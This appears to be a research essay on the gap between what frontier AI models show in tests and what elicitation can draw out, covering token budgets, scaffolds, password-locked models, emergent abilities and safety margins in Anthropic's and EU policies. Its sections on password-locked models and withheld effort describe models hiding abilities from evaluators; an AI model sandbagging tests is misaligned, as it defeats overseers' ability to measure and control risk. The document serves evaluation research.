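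A base model can often do things in hundreds of attempts that it rarely does in one, and this is the finding most likely to hold at the frontier. The claim that a base model's pass@256 sets a ceiling on later training is less likely to hold, because curriculum training, distillation and tool use have all taken models past it. If it were a firm limit, evaluators could measure it on the base model and know how far later training might go.

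Revealing an ability and adding one differ only in degree, so it is useful to ask how many attempts the base model would have needed to succeed. If it would have needed a hundred, testers can find the ability before training makes it dependable, and a cap on pretraining limits what they need to look for. Testers won't find an ability that would have taken a billion attempts, and the cap doesn't give them a figure they can use for planning.

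OpenAI could measure this for the jump that Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about most, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 at almost the same loss. It could run GPT-4o's base model 10,000 times on the tasks that o3 solves and GPT-4o does not. If the base model solved most of them, the gain came largely from ability it already had in 2024. The test would be affordable for mathematics and short programs, but much less so for tasks that take an agent hours, where reinforcement learning seems most likely to add new ability.

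## How large the gap has been found to be

Evaluators can measure how much elicitation raises a model's score without knowing whether it reveals an existing ability or adds a new one. The measured gains range from zero to dozens of percentage points. They depend heavily on the task and on how restrictive the original set-up was, so the gap on one test does not reliably predict the gap on another.

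### Letting a model work for longer

AISI has studied the simplest kind of elicitation, giving a model more tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks. The models were three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests, one of which covered ten models.

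The scaffold was deliberately plain. A model could use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, or up to 100 million in the cybersecurity tests. Whenever the record of its work grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts on the five main benchmarks, the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer had been saved.

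| Benchmark | Usual token limit in published tests | Limit in AISI's study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (software) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
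| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Where the usual limit is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range. The gain differed greatly between models on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so each one changes the score by about eight percentage points. The researchers also counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right. This is fair when a user can check the answers, for example by running tests on code, but it overstates the performance of a model that finds the right answer and then abandons it.

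The gain in software looks much larger in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, though AISI does not specify whether it means percentage points or a relative gain. The two results are compatible because some published software tests already allow 7 or 16 million tokens. Testers who stop at 1 million miss much more than those who follow the most generous practice, who miss about a point at most.

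On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the scaffold reported whether the model's answer was right, and 9 points when it did not.

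The cybersecurity results show that a low token limit can hide what models are able to do. In the capture-the-flag exercises, an agent has to find a string of text hidden in a vulnerable system. Models solved about 8% of these exercises only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some exercises took up to 50 million. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

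Even these limits may have been too low. To decide whether a score had leveled off, McFadyen and colleagues divided the gain from the final doubling of the limit by log₁₀ 2, which converts it to points per tenfold increase in tokens. They called growth weak if the result was below one point. A model that rose from 60.0% to 60.6% in the final doubling would gain about 2 points by this measure, so it would count as still improving. All ten models exceeded the one-point threshold on the capture-the-flag exercises, as did all six on TerminalBench.

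AISI also found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take. If h is the human time for a task and T is the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete it, then

T = k × h^α,

where k is a constant and α is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The data cover 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, with a lot of variation around the trend, and AISI has not tested the relationship in other fields. It puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week-long task at billions. These round numbers climb faster than the fitted α would allow, so they are only a rough guide.

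Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI expresses the effect as a time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on its cybersecurity tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Under the power law, 20 times the tokens should be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizon grew only 7-fold. Many of the remaining failures therefore probably had causes other than running out of tokens.

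An earlier AISI study, from March 2026, found that as the token limit rises, the cost of each success falls and then climbs again, because the later tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a developer who trains a model with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it.

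### Changing the scaffold

The largest recent gain from a scaffold was by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. An agent has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal, and then win in few moves, because the score compares its number of actions with that of human players.

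The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra in two scaffolds. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the Provider Adapter, it also kept its private reasoning between moves, and it condensed the history when a game got long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs at different reasoning settings.

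| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Cost (rounded) | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

The best score was 37 points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness, and it also cost less. On the games that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. The gain could not have come from extra inference compute, because the Standard harness used more.

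OpenAI had described the cause two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest moves instead of dropping them, Sol scored 38.3% and used about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirmed that these settings matter.

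ARC Prize still uses the Standard result for like-for-like comparisons because every company's model gets the same minimal interface, so differences in scores come from the models rather than from features a company built for its own model. ARC Prize also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now reports both results and labels them. Comparing one kind of result with the other makes progress look larger than it was. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which was a Standard score. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

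Much of the 37-point difference is probably not an elicitation gap in the strict sense, because ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, already keep the models' reasoning and summarize long histories. For users of those products, 99.9% is closer than 62.7% to the ability the models already show. The Standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, but it can understate the performance a model's ordinary users already get.

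Coding scaffolds have produced much smaller differences. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with the specialized products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. Neither product gave a longer time horizon, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, probably because any competent coding scaffold already gives the model what it needs. The ARC-AGI-3 harness, by contrast, lacked something that OpenAI had trained its models to rely on.

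### Gains expressed as training compute

A gain of 10 points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a gain of 10 points on a test of factual knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Let C be the computing used to train a model, and let C′ be the computing that would be needed to train a model that gets the same score without the enhancement. Then

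compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Google trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same 780 billion tokens, so the larger one took about 9 times as much compute (540/62). On two sets of school arithmetic problems, prompting the smaller model to write out its steps (chain-of-thought prompting) raised its score by more than moving to the larger model did. The prompt was therefore worth at least a ninefold increase in training compute on those problems. It needed no training, but it made answers up to ten times as long.

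Davidson and colleagues calculated such figures from published results for more than a dozen techniques, including prompts, tools, scaffolds and further training.

| Technique | Task | Gain in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Facts, arithmetic and dates | More than 20× | 0.1% | Unchanged |
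| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | Mathematics | More than 26× | 0.05% | 200× |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible steps | Short programs | More than 10× | None | About 80× |
| InstructGPT, trained on human examples and preferences | Following instructions | More than 3,900× | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5. But the gains applied to particular tasks, whereas more pretraining usually improves a model on all kinds of tasks. Toolformer did no better at translation, even with a translation tool, and the InstructGPT training did not improve results on many standard language tests. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains from chain of thought when they checked it against newer models.

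Expressing gains as equivalent training compute can also exaggerate them. Suppose ten times the training compute adds 20 points on one test and 5 points on another, and a new prompt adds 10 points on each. The prompt is then equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(10/20), or about 3, on the first test and by 10^(10/5), or 100, on the second. Very large gains can therefore come from tests on which extra pretraining hardly helps. For the same reason, multiplying the figures for several techniques does not give a valid total.

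METR used a simpler measure in its 2024 experiment with GPT-4. OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. The scaffold itself added much less and used about twice as many tokens for the same number of steps. METR may have overstated the differences, because it chose some of the tasks knowing that a similar agent could sometimes solve them.

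METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model's abilities dramatically once someone has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. OpenAI's o1, released later that year, showed how large that room was. METR could not have found this gain because it came from large-scale reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's service let outsiders fine-tune GPT-4 only on examples.

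In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pretraining compute would produce the same improvement as reasoning training. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its pretraining compute to match o1. Across several mathematics and science tests and several pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training used less than 20% more compute.

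Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much output when it reasoned at length, and Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the improvement to the longer output and half to the training. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed no benefit from reasoning, including one in which a model guesses the location of a photograph. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from.

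### Weak tests and tidy tasks

Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of academic papers examined a different way of underestimating AI by comparing the models in each study with the best model publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on Epoch AI's capability index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This shortfall is growing by about 4 points a year. Just over half of the abstracts still described their results as findings about "AI" in general.

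The median shortfall was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated when the tests took place. For many of the others, Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date, which may have inflated the larger figure. Teams that record their test dates may also choose better models. Both figures measure the distance between two models and exclude the older model's elicitation gap, which would add to the shortfall. The audit did not rerun any tests. In an illustration, Gringras and Salahshoor multiply the losses from an older model, missing tools, a weak scaffold and other shortcomings, and arrive at about 12% of what the best system could do. They warn that the calculation treats the losses as independent and that several of them also include a change of model, so the 12% isn't a measurement.

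The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, is concerned about the opposite error, overestimating what AI can do. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the difference is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose far more slowly than the forecasts did between June and October 2026.

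Some of that difference comes from how people measure human time. METR's task lengths reflect a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, a three- or fourfold difference would remain. The benchmark estimates are also extrapolated from capability scores, using a rule that five index points double the time horizon. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upward for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The factors of 33 and 41 are therefore rough, but a real difference probably remains. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can score, and much real work has unclear goals, missing information and no automatic check.

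Both errors can occur at once because they concern different comparisons. Suppose a hospital wants software that cleans up patient records. A published study tested an old model without tools and reports that AI succeeds on 20% of tidy test records. The best current model in a good scaffold succeeds on 80% of the same records. On the hospital's own records, where half the abbreviations are local and nobody has written down the rules, that system succeeds on 40%. The hospital would expect too little if it relied on the study and too much if it relied on the 80% result.

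Part of the drop from 80% to 40% could itself be an elicitation gap. If staff wrote down the rules and gave the system access to older files, it might recover some of the loss. Naam's figures don't show how much of the shortfall at OpenAI and Google is due to elicitation. Both companies have skilled users and good scaffolds, so they have probably made the easy improvements already, but reorganizing work around AI takes longer than changing a prompt.

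### Where the gap is growing

The gap at a fixed token limit is growing for long tasks in which an agent can check its progress. Among models released over the past year, the cybersecurity time horizon measured by AISI rose about 60% faster with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improve mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and only sometimes by using fewer tokens. An evaluator who keeps the same low limit will therefore miss more capability with each generation of models.

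Part of this growth comes from holding the limit fixed. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising inference costs. Models are taking on longer tasks, and they may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Suppose an agent needs 2 million tokens for a one-hour task, and its successor completes a ten-hour task with 20 million. The successor uses the same number of tokens per hour of human work, but a test that stops at 2 million tokens would miss its new ability. If evaluators raised their limits in proportion to the time a person would need, much of the apparent growth could disappear.

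Other parts of the gap are shrinking as developers build the old techniques into their models. Reasoning models now write out their steps without a special prompt. On all five benchmarks in AISI's study, newer models also gained less than older ones from splitting the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better with one long attempt. These trends are rough because they are based on only six models, but repeated attempts seem to bring out less capability than they used to. In medical conversations, more tokens brought almost no gain for any generation of models.

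Nobody can say whether the gap between what models do now and what they could do after further training is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI could estimate how much reasoning training added to GPT-4o only because OpenAI had already trained and released o1. The same estimate can't be made for today's strongest models until someone has trained them further.

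## Whether testing can find the ceiling

If a model completes a task in a test, the testers know it can do the task. If it fails, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right prompt, tool or training examples. Testing can therefore set a firm lower limit on attainable ability, but not an upper one.

More attempts solve only part of this problem. Suppose an evaluator runs a model 300 times on one task, with the same prompt and scaffold, and it fails every time. A set-up that worked 1% of the time would produce 300 straight failures only about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the true success rate is below 1%. But that limit applies only to this prompt and scaffold. Another 3,000 attempts would make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show whether the model could succeed with a method nobody tried.

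A measured gap of two points might mean that the model has little latent capability, that the testers gave up early, or that the largest gain needed training they couldn't do, as in METR's work on GPT-4.

### Models with a known ceiling

To measure how much an elicitation method misses, researchers need a model whose ceiling they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models by hiding an ability. They fine-tuned open models with about 7 billion parameters to give strong answers when a password appeared before and after the question, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password is the ceiling, and the researchers measured how close they could get to it without the password.

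The tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining what was wrong with a faulty program. For tasks with long answers, training on a single good worked answer often recovered most of the hidden ability, and training on 512 worked little better than training on four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred good answers, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program.

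The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own ceiling, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills after fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, so the results might have understated what Claude 3 could do. The same problem could arise if human experts wrote examples for a model that was better than they were.

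Training on good examples can fail to bring out a model's full ability if the model has trouble imitating them. On the faulty programs, the model stayed well below its ceiling when trained on the reference explanations, but almost reached it when trained on answers in the style of its own unlocked version.

Training the model on one locked subject usually unlocked others too, even when the researchers had given each subject its own password. That is encouraging, because evaluators can't write examples for every dangerous task. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the rest. Evaluators therefore need examples from areas where the model is underperforming, and they may not know which those are.

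The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where testers can grade answers but can't write good ones. In one version, the model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 each time. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults, but worked much less well in mathematics. There, the locked model was copying a 1-billion-parameter model that got almost nothing right, so there were few correct answers to reinforce. When the locked model produced random tokens instead, there were no good answers to reinforce.

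Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect the hidden ability in their password-locked models against clever prompts, so these models are a poor test of prompting. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared more methods, including activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. They also built a tougher kind of locked model with a training method that disrupts the internal signals behind good answers unless the password is present. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the tougher kind. They recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access it requires, but outside testers often lack that access.

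### How closely a locked model resembles an ordinary one

A password lock is a simple rule that a small change to the weights may be enough to remove, while natural gaps can depend on context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of their models on the tasks before locking them, so the hidden ability may have been unusually easy to reach. The weak answers also came from a model trained to imitate the strong one, which may have given reinforcement learning more to work with than usual.

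The researchers checked whether locks added by fine-tuning are unusually shallow. They trained small models of 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions to short strings of digits. Some models had the lock from the start of training, and others acquired it afterward. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the total was still small. This suggests that the main result doesn't depend on when the lock was added, at least for a toy task.

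A more basic limitation is that the experiments can only hide abilities that researchers already know how to bring out. For an ordinary model, nobody has a password that reveals the true ceiling. Suppose a method recovers 95% of every hidden ability in such a study, and evaluators then use it on a new model and find a gain of three points. They have good reason to think they have removed simple obstacles such as refusals and formatting problems, but much less reason to rule out a gain like the one from GPT-4o to o3, which came from a large new training program. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly note that their models test whether a method finds abilities that a prompt could reach, and leave out the further gains from tools or extensive fine-tuning.

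### What people could draw out, and what ordinary use might unlock

Elicitation tests can support two safety claims, and each needs its own assumptions. One is that nobody with access to the model could get it to do something dangerous. The test team stands in for the attackers, so the argument holds only if the team is at least as capable as they are.

A hundred full-time contractors probably have more skill and time than a lone terrorist. They can also read the same published research, so progress in the field doesn't by itself give the attacker an advantage. This comparison doesn't hold for a model with public weights, because the whole research community can work on it. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the contractors can repeat their tests as methods improve, and the developer can respond to what they find.

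A developer can partly check whether its team is good enough by comparing it with outsiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets a goal of having internal testers who find more potential jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in the company's bug bounty programs combined. However, a team could be very good at finding jailbreaks while knowing little about how to build a better scaffold.

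The other safety claim is that ordinary use won't accidentally unlock a dangerous ability that the model didn't show in testing. This could be wrong if, for example, a coding assistant failed a one-hour hacking exercise but did much better after three weeks of working in a company's systems, with full documentation and a long record of what it had already tried.

To support this claim, evaluators list reasons a model might do worse in the test than in use. It might refuse harmful requests, or imitate an average person when it could do better. They then test a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without refusing, and argue that this training has removed most of the obstacles and that any others are unlikely. If they can't defend the claim that other obstacles are unlikely, they can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. Relying on fine-tuning assumes that the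 obstacle also affects the training tasks, that better performance earns a better training score, and that training removes the obstacle.

These assumptions can fail for ordinary reasons. If evaluators train a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and test it on the other five, training will probably not remove an obstacle that affects only one of the test tasks. Human demonstrations may also teach a model the wrong approach, because agents often do best by working differently from people, for example by checking their score far more often. Some abilities, such as learning from a month of work on one project, may be impossible to train for directly. Fine-tuning may also fail to remove rare differences in behavior, which matter when a single success in thousands of attempts would be a disaster.

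A model that withholds effort during testing weakens both arguments.

### How AISI makes its searches comparable

Evaluators can at least show how hard they looked. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Its teams therefore use a shared checklist. They choose a suitable baseline, run a pilot study and keep answers to the test tasks out of the examples used for elicitation. They also look for glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting methods that might help.

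Staff report failed experiments as well as successful ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. These records also help when interpreting a small measured gap. If a team tried 40 methods and none helped, that is better evidence of a small gap than if it tried two, particularly if the 40 were very different. It still isn't proof, because all 40 could be missing the same thing. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness, for example, deleted the models' private reasoning.

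AISI also thinks elicitation could help with forecasting, because a model's best performance in an expensive set-up may show what later models will do in a normal one. It presents this idea as promising but doesn't report how accurate such forecasts have been.

### Margins in Anthropic's policy

Testers can't be certain they have found the ceiling, so some safety policies add a margin to the measured result. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", meaning that a model could be scaled up about sixfold before it reached a danger threshold.

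In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had used observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic considered the risk of serious under-elicitation low and said it had begun tracking these omissions.

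Even a well-measured sixfold buffer might have been too small. AISI cites research in which the performance gains from elicitation were equivalent to those from 5 to 20 times more training compute. If Anthropic's buffer was measured in comparable units, one good elicitation method could have used up all of it and left no room for a larger model. Anthropic defended its rough predictions by arguing that abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but that trend is little help in predicting gains from a new way of using or training the same model.

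Later versions relied more on judgment. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. The main text of version 3.1, from April, sets no numerical margin for elicitation. Anthropic explains there that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it thinks developers should instead make a strong argument that their systems are safe. Its summaries of versions 3.2 and 3.3, the latter from May, mention no new margin.

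Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for continuing. Those reasons have to include any allowance for undiscovered ability. This is more flexible than a fixed buffer, and probably more honest than a number the company couldn't measure. But outsiders can judge the argument only if they know how thoroughly staff tried to draw out each model's abilities, and the policy's list of required contents does not mention elicitation. The policy requires outside review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, though Anthropic says it is working toward wider use of outside review.

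### What the EU code asks for

The European Union has made the missing elicitation a formal duty. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. The drafters wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the underlying legal obligations. Signing is voluntary, and developers can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

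The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for under-elicitation in the tests, improvements in ability after the tests, and people getting around the safeguards. The first two correspond to G and ΔA in the earlier formula, so the code covers both reasons why a measured score can be too low. It does not specify the size of the margin, which only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

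Elicitation must be at least state of the art, and must match the resources of people who might misuse the model and the way its developer expects it to be used. Examples of elicitation include changing the scaffold, tools, inference compute and prompts, and fine-tuning the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared this requirement with the practice of eight companies. It found reports of flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests, and of scoring by the best of five attempts in tests on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. METR (2025) included the same requirements for elicitation and safety margins in an example framework that companies can adapt.

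"State of the art" covers only methods that people already know, so a signatory could meet every requirement and still miss a gain from a later invention. The reporting rules help somewhat. Before release, a company must give the EU's AI Office a justification for its margin, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. If one of those conditions arises, the company must reassess the risks. A careful company might list a new scaffold that doubles the model's score on a hacking test as one such condition.

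Companies must also describe how they elicited the model's capabilities and provide at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A reviewer could then spot an agent that gave up early or never received its full instructions. After release, companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. Those evaluators may find abilities that the company missed, but users will already have access to the model by then.

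### Choosing the size of a margin

Suppose a company decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it could score 70 or more on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Its evaluators try hard to elicit the model's best performance and measure a score of 52. They then add one allowance for ability they may have missed and another for methods that people may discover before the next test.

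| | Smaller allowance | Larger allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score after elicitation | 52 | 52 |
| Allowance for missed ability | 7 | 13 |
| Allowance for later gains | 5 | 8 |
| Highest score to plan for | 64 | 73 |
| Threshold | 70 | 70 |
| Decision | Release with ordinary safeguards | Add extra safeguards first |

Four months after release, users combine a new scaffold with a larger token budget, and the model scores 71. If the company used the smaller allowance, it has had too little protection in place for those months, even though its measurement of 52 was correct. Any total allowance of 18 points or more would have led it to add the safeguards before release.

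A larger allowance also puts extra safeguards on models that don't need them. With an allowance of 21 points, every model that scores 49 or more must have them, including some that nobody will ever get past 60. The safeguards may block legitimate security work, and a company that sees many false alarms will be under pressure to reduce the allowance.

Past errors are the best available guide to how large the margin should be, and under the EU code the margin should reflect the accuracy of earlier assessments. Suppose the company's last five models eventually scored 4, 6, 7, 9 and 21 points higher than its evaluators had measured before release. A margin equal to the average, 9.4 points, would have covered four of the five. Covering all five would have required 21 points, a figure that depends on a single model. Real shortfalls are probably larger than the recorded ones, because people mostly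 stop working on an old model once a better one is available.

The time between tests also affects the total margin needed. In October 2024, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six, partly because short deadlines led to rushed elicitation. With more time, testers should miss less of a model's ability, but outsiders also have longer to find new methods. If those methods add about one point a month, the longer interval requires three more points of margin for later gains. The total margin therefore shrinks only if the extra time lets testers find more than three points they would otherwise have missed.

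## Where past jumps came from

A margin based on past errors protects a developer only if the next jump resembles earlier ones, so the causes of those earlier jumps matter. Shown ability rises when attainable ability rises or when the elicitation gap narrows. A test score can also jump while the underlying skill improves gradually, if the test gives no credit for partial success.

### All-or-nothing scores

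Researchers first documented such leaps in base models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and called them emergent. The smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion parameters did far better than chance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. By this definition, extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted an emergent ability.

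Researchers could also misjudge why a model failed at a given size. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of word meanings in context. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested changing them. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without those changes.

Elicitation methods can emerge in the same way. In Google's LaMDA models, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only from roughly 100 billion parameters. A tester who had tried the method on a small model would have measured no gain and had little reason to expect one from a larger model. The elicitation gap can therefore open suddenly as models grow, even before anyone uses the method that would close it.

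*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that much of the suddenness came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose a task has L steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the whole task with probability p^L. If p rises smoothly as models grow, p^L stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. These are the figures for a task with 32 steps.

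| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Average steps before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 97% | 38% | 20 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

An evaluator who gives each model ten attempts will probably see the 90% model fail every time and the 97% model succeed about four times. That looks like a new ability, but the better model just makes the same kind of mistakes less often.

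Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps came from how performance was measured, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Scores jumped when only fully correct answers counted, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong symbols. Adding more test questions also made the jump disappear, because a short test cannot distinguish a success rate of 0.5% from zero. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under exact match or multiple choice scoring, neither of which gives partial credit.

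Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this when they found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models already assigned higher probabilities to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They considered the explanation incomplete, though, because leaps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer for one slip to spoil. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that a multiple-choice score changes abruptly when the right option overtakes the others. The leaps in LaMDA's results vanished when they scored the model's probabilities instead of its choices. But in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still found a sharp bend on MMLU and on a test of everyday knowledge when they scored the probability of the right answer.

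The scoring therefore explains many of the early leaps but not all of them, and even the leaps it explains can be harmful. An intruder who completes 20 of the 32 steps in an attack has not taken over the network, so a pass/fail score often matches the damage better than a gradual one. The average number of completed steps is still useful as a warning, because an evaluator who tracked it would see progress long before the first complete attack.

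### Seeing an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues looked for a way to predict a jump even when every existing model scores at chance. They fine-tuned weak models on a task and found that the ability then appeared at a higher pretraining loss, meaning in a less capable model. With more fine-tuning examples, it appeared at a still higher loss.

For each amount of fine-tuning data, they described the results with a flat line that bends upward:

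score = b + s × max(E − L, 0).

L is the model's pretraining loss, b is the score from guessing, s is how steeply the score climbs, and E is the loss at which it starts to climb. They then described how E moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c,

where the data determine k, α and c. To predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

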